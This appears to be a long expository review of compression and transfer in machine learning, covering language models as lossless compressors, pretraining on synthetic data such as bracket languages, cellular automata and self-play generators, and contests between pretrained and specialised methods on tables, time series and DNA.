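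Lossless compression makes a file smaller in such a way that the original can be recovered exactly. A method called arithmetic coding can turn any next-token predictor into a lossless compressor. Suppose a picture contains only dark and light pixels. A predictor gives the first pixel a 50% chance of being dark, and gives every later pixel a 75% chance of matching the one before it. To encode the sequence dark, dark, dark:

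1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. Dark gets the lower half, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.5.
2. Dark now has a probability of 75%, so it gets the lower three quarters of what is left, 0–0.375.
3. The same step for the third pixel leaves 0–0.28125.
4. Find the shortest string of bits that identifies a range inside this interval. The bits 00 stand for all numbers from 0 to 0.25, so two bits are enough for three pixels.

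The predictor is wrong twice on the sequence dark, light, dark, so the sequence ends in the much smaller interval 0.375–0.40625 and needs five bits, 01100. To decompress it, the receiver runs the same predictor, checks which part of the interval the number falls in, and recovers the pixels one at a time.

Encoding a token to which a model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Next-token training minimises this quantity, so a language model's training error on a text is also the text's compressed size. No lossless compressor can shorten every file, for the same reason that most strings have no short program. A compressor therefore needs an inductive bias, as a learner does, and its results show which data that bias suits.

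### A text model on pictures and speech

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied this method to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, and to Meta's Llama 2. They tested the models on a gigabyte of greyscale image patches from ImageNet and a gigabyte of speech from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection, both split into 2,048-byte pieces. Each byte became a text character, so the input looked like gibberish. The models could adapt to it only from the earlier characters in the same piece.

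PNG is a standard lossless format for images, FLAC is one for sound, and LZMA2 is a general-purpose compressor. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. The standard compressors were tested on whole datasets and on short pieces, and the table shows the better result.

| Compressor | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
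| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% | 58.5% |
| FLAC | 60.9% | 30.3% | 60.9% |
| LZMA2 | 57.9% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,453% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,048% |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 215.8% | 228.2% | 216.5% |

The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, which don't match the detailed results. By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text beat the specialised formats on the kinds of data they were designed for.

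Counting the size of the model reverses this result, because the receiver needs the model to decompress the data. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the data only one. Chinchilla saves 10.5% of the original size compared with PNG, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of such images before the savings exceeded the size of its weights.

Counting the weights is clearly right when judging a practical compressor, but it matters less when judging transfer. The main reason to count them is that a program could do well by storing the test data, whereas Chinchilla's training data was text. Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that websites included some of the images or recordings in text form. The result is therefore real evidence that a text-trained network can pick up regularities in pixels and sound waves.

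The large models probably transfer a general skill at continuing patterns, not knowledge about pictures. Learning the statistics of English is not enough, since the small transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of both datasets. The large models were trained on much more varied text, including code.

PNG is also a rather weak example of a specialised method. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) notes that the image result covers only greyscale images and classical formats. Treating the three colour channels of an ordinary photograph as separate greyscale images works poorly, so the paper adapts the language model for colour.

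### Small transformers trained on raw bytes

A transformer with a few million weights is small enough to compete with other compressors even when its own size is counted in the compressed total. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained such networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or a mixture of these. They fed in raw bytes, without a tokeniser, and tested each network on a gigabyte of data from sources it had not trained on.

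With the model's size counted, the best network compressed sound to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Networks trained on images also beat PNG and the newer JPEG-XL. One design did this for every type of data, which counts against the strong reading of the specialisation claim, but the researchers adjusted some settings to the data. For example, text worked best with at most 2,048 bytes of context, and images with 8,192.

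However, weight transfer failed, as no network beat the standard compressors on a type of data missing from its training. Compared with networks trained on a single type, a network trained on all three compressed mixed data much better and each individual type only slightly worse. But training on one type did little or nothing to improve the compression of another. A network trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus the same amount of images or sound.

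Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues take the contrast with Chinchilla as a sign that small and very large models differ qualitatively. Their experiment can't establish the cause, because the large models differ in training data as well as size.

### Full-quality sound

The speech result for large models has since proved fragile. Delétang and colleagues had reduced each sound sample from 16 bits to 8, but people rarely distribute recordings at that quality. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) repeated the test with Llama 2 on 12 collections at their original quality, and also trained transformers directly on the sound. The table shows some of their results as compressed size relative to the original, excluding the size of the models.

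| Recordings | FLAC | Llama 2, trained on text | Transformer trained on sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 105% | 56% | 48% |
| Beethoven piano sonatas, 8-bit | 59% | 75% | 13% |
| LibriSpeech, 16-bit | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Commercial music, 16-bit | 57% | 79% | 54% |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61% | 93% | 68% |

FLAC compressed 11 of the 12 collections better than Llama 2 did, including LibriSpeech, the source of the original speech result. Llama 2 did better only on the spoken digits, which FLAC failed to compress. When Long and colleagues reduced the other recordings to 8 bits, Llama 2 beat FLAC on only one more collection, which contained sound effects. Their excerpts held half as many samples as those in the 2023 experiment, which gave the model less to adapt to and may explain part of the difference between the results. A version of Llama 2 with almost twice as many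 weights was little better and often worse.

The transformers trained on sound did much better, beating FLAC on every 8-bit and 16-bit collection. A single network trained on all the collections performed about as well as the separate ones. So the general architecture works for sound, although these networks run orders of magnitude more slowly than FLAC. Weights learned from text, however, add little to what a specialised format already provides.

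FLAC kept its lead only on 24-bit music. Long and colleagues suspect that the lowest bits of these recordings are mostly inaudible noise. Noise has no pattern for a network to learn, and FLAC's simple fixed assumption about the noise may already be close to the best possible.

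## Pretraining on artificial data with no real-world content

A network trained on much of the web may do well on new data because its training data included something similar. Researchers can rule this out by pretraining on program-generated sequences that contain no facts about the world. If this still helps with English or photographs, whatever carries over must be abstract, such as copying, nesting, recursion or tracking things over long distances. A rival explanation is that pretraining of any kind leaves the weights in a state that makes later training run more smoothly. In robot control, pretraining on random tokens helped at least as much as pretraining on Wikipedia, so good controls are essential in these experiments too.

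In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky studied music, code and nested parentheses as pretraining data for models of human language. Other researchers have pretrained image networks on computer-drawn fractals and pretrained networks for tabular data on synthetic tables.

### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) compared four formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) by training transformers briefly on one of them and then on web text.

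| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single bracket | Every bracket closes | ((())) |
| Nested brackets | The bracket opened last closes first | ([{}]) |
| Crossing brackets | Every bracket closes, but different types may cross | ([{])} |
| Copying | The second half repeats the first | 123123 |

The nested and crossing languages had 64 types of bracket. In the main experiment, networks with 160 million weights then trained on about 665 million tokens of text. Crossing brackets led to the lowest error on text, followed by nested brackets, and both beat a control that used extra web text in the first stage. The copying language didn't lower the error. Random strings led to higher error than skipping the first stage, so the smoother-training explanation is less convincing here than in robot control.

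In another control, Hu and colleagues generated strings without the crossing-bracket rule but with the same frequencies of single brackets, neighbouring pairs or neighbouring triples. Pretraining on any of these worked less well than pretraining on the original bracket language.

The success of crossing brackets suggests that strict nesting isn't essential. To predict the string ([{])}, a network has to track which brackets are still open, but not the order in which they opened. Hu and colleagues propose that a useful language needs hierarchical structure, as human grammar has, and that transformers must be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. By their analysis, crossing brackets meet both conditions, while nested brackets meet only the first. However, the single-bracket language also meets both and lowered the error less than nested brackets did, so these conditions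 can't fully explain the results.

Pretraining on crossing brackets worked best at about 30 million tokens, and too much training on any of the helpful artificial languages did harm. Even at the best amount, scores fell on some grammar tests, which is a case of negative transfer.

### Random programs and random networks

Brackets already reflect a guess about what human language requires. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used a much broader source, random programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, loop and produce output. The language can express any computation, so a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing one that does is negligible.

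The team ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict its output, which was at most 256 symbols long. They wanted to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and favours short ones. Their networks were small, with at most six layers in the transformers. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers did slightly better than random guessing. The team tested transfer only on other artificial data, so the experiment provides no evidence about real data.

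Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, did test real data. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Fill a store with sequences. Half repeat a single character and half consist of random characters.
2. Create an LSTM with random weights, feed it some of the stored sequences, and replace them with its output.
3. Draw a fresh batch from the store and train a transformer to predict it.
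4. Return to step 2 with a new random LSTM.

Over time, many of the sequences pass through several random LSTMs. The output is gibberish, but some characters and patterns recur. These characters differ between LSTMs, so memorising them does not help. The transformer can still learn general rules, such as predicting that a character that has been common so far will stay common.

Before training on any real text, Bloem's transformer predicted Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of code better than a Markov model. The Markov model predicted each character from up to five preceding ones, using counts from the same passage. Larger transformers did better on the real data. But the method failed on some very simple patterns, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

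Bloem then fine-tuned a pretrained network on Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system. It learned faster than a network trained from scratch, but the two reached a similar final error. With a higher learning rate, they ended with the same error, although both were sometimes unstable.

Random programs like those of Grau-Moya and colleagues were a less effective source of pretraining data than random LSTMs. Bloem suggests that LSTMs may have a bias better suited to text, or may do more computation in the same time.

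### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once according to a local rule. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) uses a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible states per cell. The rule for each training sequence is a new tiny neural network with random weights, which computes a cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each 2 × 2 block of cells becomes one token, so a grid takes up 36 tokens. To predict the next grid well, the transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

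Lee and colleagues trained networks with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of automata data, then on web text, mathematics or code. Perplexity was typically 4–6% lower than without the first stage. A 6% reduction is equivalent to about 0.09 fewer bits per token. A first stage on automata also worked better than one on 1.6 billion tokens of English, about ten times as much data.

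The effect on task performance was less consistent. With 32 attempts at each problem, a network with 1.6 billion weights solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems after automata pretraining, compared with 36.6% without it. A gain on one programming test was not statistically significant. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

Lee and colleagues also tested the smoother-training explanation. The pretrained network still did better than one whose initial weights imitated simple statistics of trained weights. The frozen GPT-2 experiment used a similar control, matched random weights, which accounted for half of the gain on proteins.

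The best automata depended on the later domain. Lee and colleagues measured how much each sequence shrank under gzip compression. For web text, the most useful sequences stayed above 50% of their original size, while for code the best range was 30–40%. Real web text shrinks to 60–70% and the code they used to 32%, so the artificial data helped most when it was roughly as compressible as the real data. This partly supports the specialisation claim, since engineers who want the best results would have to choose different artificial data for each domain, even with the same architecture.

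### A generator that learns

In the experiments so far, researchers designed the artificial data themselves. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to produce it. This generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and a learner predicts the output byte by byte. The generator and learner are both transformers that start from random weights.

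The generator's reward depends on how training on a sequence would change the learner's weights. It is high when the change lies along the line in which the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. A sequence that the learner has already mastered hardly moves the weights, and noise moves them in unrelated directions, so neither gets a high reward. Rewarding difficulty instead would fail, because the generator could produce random bytes.

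Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that print the Fibonacci sequence and powers of 3, both modulo 256. The team found neither kind of sequence among 164 million randomly sampled programs.

The table gives errors in bits per byte for learners with 1 million weights trained on no real data. Lower is better, and a predictor that assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values scores 8.

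| Test data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Part of the improvement is basic. The DNA file uses only eight symbols, so a predictor that uses only this fact can reach 3 bits, and the learner trained on random programs did no better. On web text, a fixed table of English character frequencies would score roughly 4.5 to 5 bits, better than the self-play learner, and large language models score below 1. On random bytes, no predictor can average below 8 bits, and one biased toward patterns does slightly worse.

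Larger learners did better, up to the limit of about 24 million weights. Cowsik and colleagues also compared self-play with training on random grammars, which build phrases out of smaller phrases. The grammars gave learners a narrower bias that suited text and code, and led to better predictions in those domains. Self-play led to better predictions of images, music and speech.

The "zero data" in the title is a slight overstatement. Training used no real data, but the team used results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

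To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the usual scaling formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

L is the error and N is the number of weights, as before. D_c measures information specific to a domain, such as English vocabulary, and D_u measures patterns that many domains share. Self-play increases only D_u, so the error should fall towards a minimum set by the missing domain-specific information.

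The error fell as computing power increased, at rates broadly similar to those reported for training on real data. The team cautiously takes this as a sign that shared patterns account for an important part of what models learn in ordinary pretraining. The inference is weak because two different processes can improve at similar rates, and the experiment didn't measure D_c or D_u separately.

### Which skills carry over

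Tests with fixed weights show more directly what the self-play networks learned. Each network received a few solved examples of a task, followed by a new case. With enough examples, the self-play network was almost always correct when reversing strings, looking up pairs it had seen earlier, and following a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. It could also learn to add two bytes or pick the largest byte. Networks trained on random programs learned little of this, and those trained on grammars were mainly good at look-up.

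On the addition task, the network's predictions changed in stages. At first it predicted the most common bytes overall. After a few examples it started copying earlier bytes, then became less confident when this gave wrong answers. After about four examples it began to get the lower four bits of the sum right, and after eight the upper four as well. This looks like working out a rule from context, which is also necessary for predicting the cellular automata.

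Two experiments suggest that much of the transferable skill is in the attention layers. When Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network after pretraining on automata, resetting the attention layers impaired later learning most. On web text, keeping the feed-forward layers gave worse results than resetting them, presumably because they had adapted to the automata.

Each layer of the network runs several attention steps, called attention heads, side by side. Hu and colleagues identified the half of the heads that mattered most for crossing brackets, then trained the whole network on text. Afterwards, the network predicted text much better with only those heads than with a random half, so it had evidently reused them for English.

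The evidence on copying is less clear. Lee and colleagues found that their pretrained networks had 22 times as many heads suited to finding earlier occurrences of a token as networks with random weights. Such heads help a network continue a pattern it has seen before. But pretraining on the pure copying language of Hu and colleagues did not lower the error on text, although it improved judgements of grammar. This is possibly because a copied string can be predicted by looking back a fixed distance, whereas in English the relevant earlier word may be anywhere.

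### How much the gains are worth

The table compares how much real data a network needed to reach a given error with and without artificial pretraining. The totals for brackets and automata include the artificial tokens, but the total for self-play does not.

| Artificial data | Network size (weights) | Artificial tokens | Tokens needed from scratch | Tokens needed after artificial pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
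| Crossing brackets (Hu and colleagues) | 1 billion | 0.03 billion | 1.63 billion, text | 1.10 billion |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | 3 billion | 0.16 billion | 98 billion, text | about 61 billion |
| Self-play (Cowsik and colleagues) | 24 million | up to 34 billion | 0.59 billion, images | 0.42 billion |

Each bracket token saved about 17 tokens of text, and each automaton token saved more than 200. Self-play, by contrast, took roughly 200 artificial tokens for every image token saved, and Bloem's method took about 10 billion artificial characters to save around half a billion real ones. Bloem, like Cowsik and colleagues, points out that one pretrained network can serve many later tasks, which spreads the initial training across them. Still, the generators that people had chosen or tuned with text in mind saved far more real data per unit of artificial data than those meant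 to be universal.

A head start also matters most when training stops early. The network in the bracket experiment, with 1 billion weights, was trained on less than a tenth of the about 20 billion tokens that a common rule of thumb recommends for its size. In the self-play experiment, the difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

The automaton experiment is the best test of scale. Its largest run went beyond the rule of thumb, and the advantage lasted to the end. On one collection of web text, the reduction in perplexity grew from 4% to 6% as the network grew from 1.6 to 3 billion weights. On another, it was 8.6% for the best network with 400 million weights but 5.8% with 3 billion. The gain therefore persists at moderate scale, with no clear trend as networks grow. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens, a range that Lee and colleagues leave to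 future work.

Even the best of these gains are small beside those from ordinary pretraining, which also has to supply all the vocabulary and facts.

### The bias that data cannot supply

Artificial data alone can't explain why a network succeeds on inputs unlike any it has seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning from earlier tasks. The proof treats each task as a single training example. If every sequence of tasks is equally likely, the earlier tasks give no information about the next one, however many there were. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts with a bias from outside the data.

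They apply the same reasoning to evolution. Suppose a population starts with every possible behaviour in equal numbers, and each day only the creatures that respond correctly to one input survive. On a new input, the survivors do no better than chance.

In artificial pretraining, the architecture and training method must therefore add a bias of their own. A lookup table that stored every program output and guessed at random elsewhere would fit the artificial data perfectly but be useless for English. A transformer trained on the same outputs does better only because it treats English as similar to them in certain respects, and the outputs don't determine which respects.

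The experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues shows this bias. After training on random programs, transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs transferred best to sequences from Markov processes. In a separate test on Markov sequences four times as long as those in training, LSTMs performed well but transformers failed.

The training method matters as well as the architecture. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a transformer by hand that solves an algorithmic task with a simple, general method. Standard training from random weights failed to find such a solution, even with an objective that favoured it.

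## Tables, time series and genomes, where specialised methods have held out

Specialised methods still matched or beat large neural networks on tables, time series and genomes long after transformers had become the standard for text. This is the strongest evidence for the specialisation claim. Specialised methods have since lost some, but not all, of that lead. Some of the data contain little for any method to learn, so a simple specialised method does as well as a large general one.

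### Decision trees against neural networks

In a typical table, each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a property, such as age or income. The task is to predict one column from the others. The usual tool is the decision tree, a flowchart of questions about single columns, such as whether age is above 50. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular versions.

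*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compares three tree-based methods with four neural networks, two of them transformers, on 45 datasets from varied fields. The team used at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison and tried about 400 hyperparameter settings per dataset. The tree-based methods won no matter how many settings the team allowed, so poor tuning can't explain the gap.

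The team then altered the data to find out what the trees were exploiting:

- **Irregular functions.** Smoothing the training labels, so that similar rows got similar values, made the trees much less accurate but barely affected the networks. The real tables evidently contain abrupt jumps that trees pick up and networks miss.
- **Uninformative columns.** Dropping the less useful half of the columns hardly changed the accuracy of boosted trees. Removing such columns narrowed the gap between trees and plain networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.
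- **No rotation symmetry.** A rotation replaces the columns with weighted mixtures of them and loses no information. After random rotations the ranking reversed, and the networks beat the trees.

Rotating a table's columns can make a simple rule hard for a decision tree to learn. Suppose the right answer depends only on whether a person is under 30, and the table has two columns, age and years at the current address. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. "Age under 30" becomes "the two new columns add up to less than 42.4". A tree that splits on one column at a time can only approximate this rule with a long series of splits. A plain network mixes all the columns in its first layer anyway, so it learns equally well from either version. The three-bit learner had the same problem as the tree when its inputs were recoded.

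The performance of tree-based models on tables is about the best evidence there is for the specialisation claim. These models have an identifiable bias, the assumption that each column means something on its own, and they lose their advantage when the data no longer fit it. But the same bias worked across dozens of unrelated tables, so it suits tables in general rather than one particular problem.

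### A transformer trained on invented tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, presented TabPFN, a transformer that learned to predict from tables without seeing a real one in pretraining. The team produced its training data roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random causal graph, in which some quantities determine others.
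2. Give each link a random rule, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a division into categories, and add noise.
3. Feed random numbers into the start of the graph, once for each row, and compute everything that depends on them.
4. Pick some of the quantities as columns and one as the target, then add complications such as missing values.
5. Hide the target in some rows and train the transformer to predict it from the rest of the table.

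Training used about 100 million of these tables and took two weeks on eight graphics cards. After that the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a new table with some rows labelled and some not, and TabPFN fills in the missing labels in one pass through the network. The method approximates Bayesian prediction with the table generator as the prior, so TabPFN's inductive bias comes from what its designers put into the generator and from the architecture.

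Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0.

| Method | Predicting categories | Predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |

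Without tuning, TabPFN predicted categories in 2.8 seconds on average and beat rivals that had been tuned for four hours. It also won on the benchmark where trees had beaten neural networks in 2022. But a single prediction on a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns took 0.2 seconds, a thousand times as long as with CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues still expected trees and similar methods to do better on larger tables and on numerical targets with very abrupt jumps.

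The design addresses each of the weaknesses found in 2022. Decision trees inside the generator produce abrupt jumps. Parts of the causal graph unconnected to the target produce uninformative columns. The architecture represents cells separately or in small groups, and applies attention along each row, then down each column. It therefore treats columns as distinct, but their order makes no difference.

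TabPFN's success counts against the idea that every problem needs its own learner, because one set of weights handles medical, financial and physical data without being adjusted to any of them. But it supports the more modest idea that each broad kind of data benefits from its own bias, because people designed the training data and attention pattern for tables, and nothing came from text or images.

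### Where the contest over tables stands in 2026

*Beyond IID* (2026) compared three pretrained table models with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets selected by hand from 1,128. Only the conventional methods were allowed tuning. The pretrained models were clearly best on half of the datasets, level with the best conventional method on another 20%, and clearly worse on the remaining 42.

Two properties predicted a worse ranking for the pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows, and a grouped test, in which the test rows come from a source missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Predicting later rows from earlier ones had also looked like a weakness, but 57% of the datasets with that task had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and the effect was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for size. Several authors work at Prior Labs,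 which develops TabPFN, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

Prior Labs' next model narrowed the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network with 220 million weights that accepts tables with a million rows. The network ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark, and first overall on the benchmark from *Beyond IID*. Its developers adjusted the table generator to produce more of the kinds of data on which earlier versions had done badly, including grouped data.

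Conventional methods still lead on large, grouped and time-ordered tables, though TabPFN-3.5 matches them on grouped and time-ordered tables with up to 100,000 rows. The result on grouped tables is slightly generous to TabPFN-3.5, because Prior Labs let its models see which group each row belonged to in some datasets where the benchmark normally removes this information.

Tuned combinations of multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, have replaced trees as the leading methods on these harder tables. They are trained from scratch on each table. Trees were therefore ahead mostly because networks had not yet caught up, and now they have. Fitting a model to a particular large table still has an advantage over relying on a pretrained one. That is less surprising, since a million rows can supply much of what a pretrained bias would otherwise have to. Pretrained models don't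 always win on small tables either. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie on medical data.

### Language models as forecasters

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a city's hourly electricity use. Forecasting one closely resembles next-token prediction, and several teams have built forecasters around pretrained language models.

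In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three of these forecasters by deleting the language model, or replacing it with one attention layer or one small transformer block, and then training each altered version. They used 13 datasets and two measures of error, which gave 26 comparisons for each forecaster.

| Forecaster | Language model inside | Comparisons won by a version without it |
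|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | LLaMA | 26 of 26 |
| CALF | GPT-2 | 22 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | 19 of 26 |

These counts somewhat understate the original forecaster's performance, because it had to beat three alternatives at once. Deleting the language model from Time-LLM lowered the error in 16 of the 26 comparisons and raised it in nine, with one tie. That is still a poor result for a component with more than 6 billion weights. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the version without the language model took about two minutes.

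Other tests in the same work also found no sign of useful transfer. CALF did at least as well with a randomly initialised language model as with a pretrained one. Shuffling the input series reduced performance no more in the versions with a language model than in those without, although a model that had learned about order from text should have been affected more. With only 10% of the training data, where pretraining ought to help most, Time-LLM performed equally well with and without its language model, and CALF did better without one in 12 of 14 comparisons.

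Later work disputes part of this. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) adapts the language model T5 using a large collection of time series and argues that starting from language weights gives a lasting advantage. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 tests of one design. But random weights are a weak baseline there, because they also did worse than no language model at all. Removing the language model gave the lowest error on five of the 17 tests.

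*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Language-trained networks started to improve within the first 10 to 100 training steps, well before networks with random weights, but by step 4,096 the two had similar errors. A team that stops training early will therefore find a large benefit from language that may disappear with longer training. The frozen GPT-2 experiments had much the same problem.

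### Forecasters trained on time series

Networks pretrained on time series have done much better, but in 2024 they barely outperformed autoregression, a very old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) noticed that autoregression in standard software usually uses only about five past values, and they allowed up to 512.

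On 28 forecasting tasks, the usual automated method, Auto-ARIMA, had an average error of 0.896. A long-memory version with 513 parameters had an error of 0.551, and the best pretrained network, with 5 million parameters, had 0.538. Nearly all of pretraining's apparent advantage over classical forecasting on these tasks came from a default setting in Auto-ARIMA.

Newer forecasters have a clearer lead. They work zero-shot, forecasting a new series from its history without any training on it. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer from Amazon with 120 million weights. The model cuts each series into patches, then alternates attention along time with attention across related series, such as sales and promotion dates. To teach it how series influence each other, the team generated artificial groups of series with random links, some immediate and some delayed.

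The main test was fev-bench, a collection of 100 tasks from areas such as energy, retail and health. Scores are percentage improvements over repeating the last season's values. Chronos-2 scored 11.8 points higher than the best method trained on each task separately. The benchmark's paper, *fev-bench* (2025), had already found that every pretrained forecaster it tested was substantially more accurate than the best statistical and task-specific models. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three zero-shot models beat every statistical and neural baseline it lists on another benchmark, GIFT-Eval.

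However, several of Chronos-2's developers also created fev-bench, and Ansari and colleagues do not list long-memory autoregression among their baselines. Leakage is a bigger worry. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the test series itself was in the training data, from indirect leakage, where the training data included a closely related series, such as one from another sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days. The paper cites an experiment in which adding or removing such related series changed a small transformer's error by about 12% on average.

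Clean test data are also scarce. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters, of which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. The original *Chronos-2* report (2025) acknowledges some overlap between the model's training data and the training portions of GIFT-Eval, but not the test portions.

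Training only on artificial series avoids leakage, and it works fairly well. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) reports strong results across varied benchmarks from networks trained only on simulations. In *TAFSUT*, Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on series from a new generator, and it was the most accurate of the models they compared that used only artificial data. It became competitive with the leading open models only after they adapted it to real data, so the generator can't yet fully replace real data. Leakage probably inflates some of the published leads, but it can't be the whole reason that pretrained forecasters work.

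Training on tables even transfers somewhat to time series. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5, with no additional training on time series, beat an earlier TabPFN made specifically for forecasting. TabPFN-3.5 is also larger and better in general, so this result doesn't show that specialising was useless.

### Simulated series with a known rule

Simulation also lets researchers check a forecaster against the rule that produced the data. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine known processes and used them to compare classical methods with TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million weights that Google released in August 2026. The series were new, although TimesFM-3 may have trained on similar types of artificial series.

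Neither the pretrained forecasters nor the classical methods won overall. In forecasts 12 steps ahead, TimesFM-3's average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for each type and length of series, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. The classical methods failed worst when the history covered only two seasonal cycles, too few for the automatic methods to fit a seasonal pattern. A pretrained network can use what it learned about seasons from other data. Of the five pretrained forecasters tested, only TimesFM-3 stayed this close to the best method across all types and lengths of series, and it did not do so in forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead.

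Automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series generated by ARIMA-family processes when at least four seasonal cycles of data were available. Like the single-bit learner in its orderly world, ARIMA searches only among rules of the right form, and here it had enough data to find the right one. More training might narrow the gap for TimesFM-3, but no method can beat the correct rule on average.

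On simulated intermittent demand, meaning occasional sales of a slow-moving product, TimesFM-3 did no better than simple benchmarks based on past sales. Each period had a 30% chance of a sale, whatever had happened before. A model can therefore learn from the history how often sales occur and how big they are, but not when the next one will come. Since 70% of periods have no sale, always predicting zero gives the lowest expected absolute error. A tie on such data is not evidence for specialised methods, because the timing of sales is as unpredictable as a label in the theorem's uniformly random world.

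Real data are harder to classify. On 101 economic series recorded after the models' documented training data ended, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. These series may contain little predictable structure beyond what simple methods capture, or every method tested may miss something. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh and worse than the top four. Those series clearly contained structure that the best specialised entries captured and TimesFM-3 missed.

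### Genomes and satellite images

Xu and colleagues also tested pretrained networks for DNA and satellite images. Their baseline was an automated procedure that starts from a standard convolutional network, adjusts the width and spacing of its filters, tunes the training settings, and trains only on the task's own data. The table shows some of their results on 18 DNA tasks, such as finding the regions that switch genes on.

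| Network | Weights | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically tuned convolutional network | up to 10.5 million | none | 0.761 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| HyenaDNA-1K | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion | 0.708 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 |
| Wide ResNet, standard filters | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 |
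| Nucleotide Transformer, human genomes | 2.5 billion | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 |

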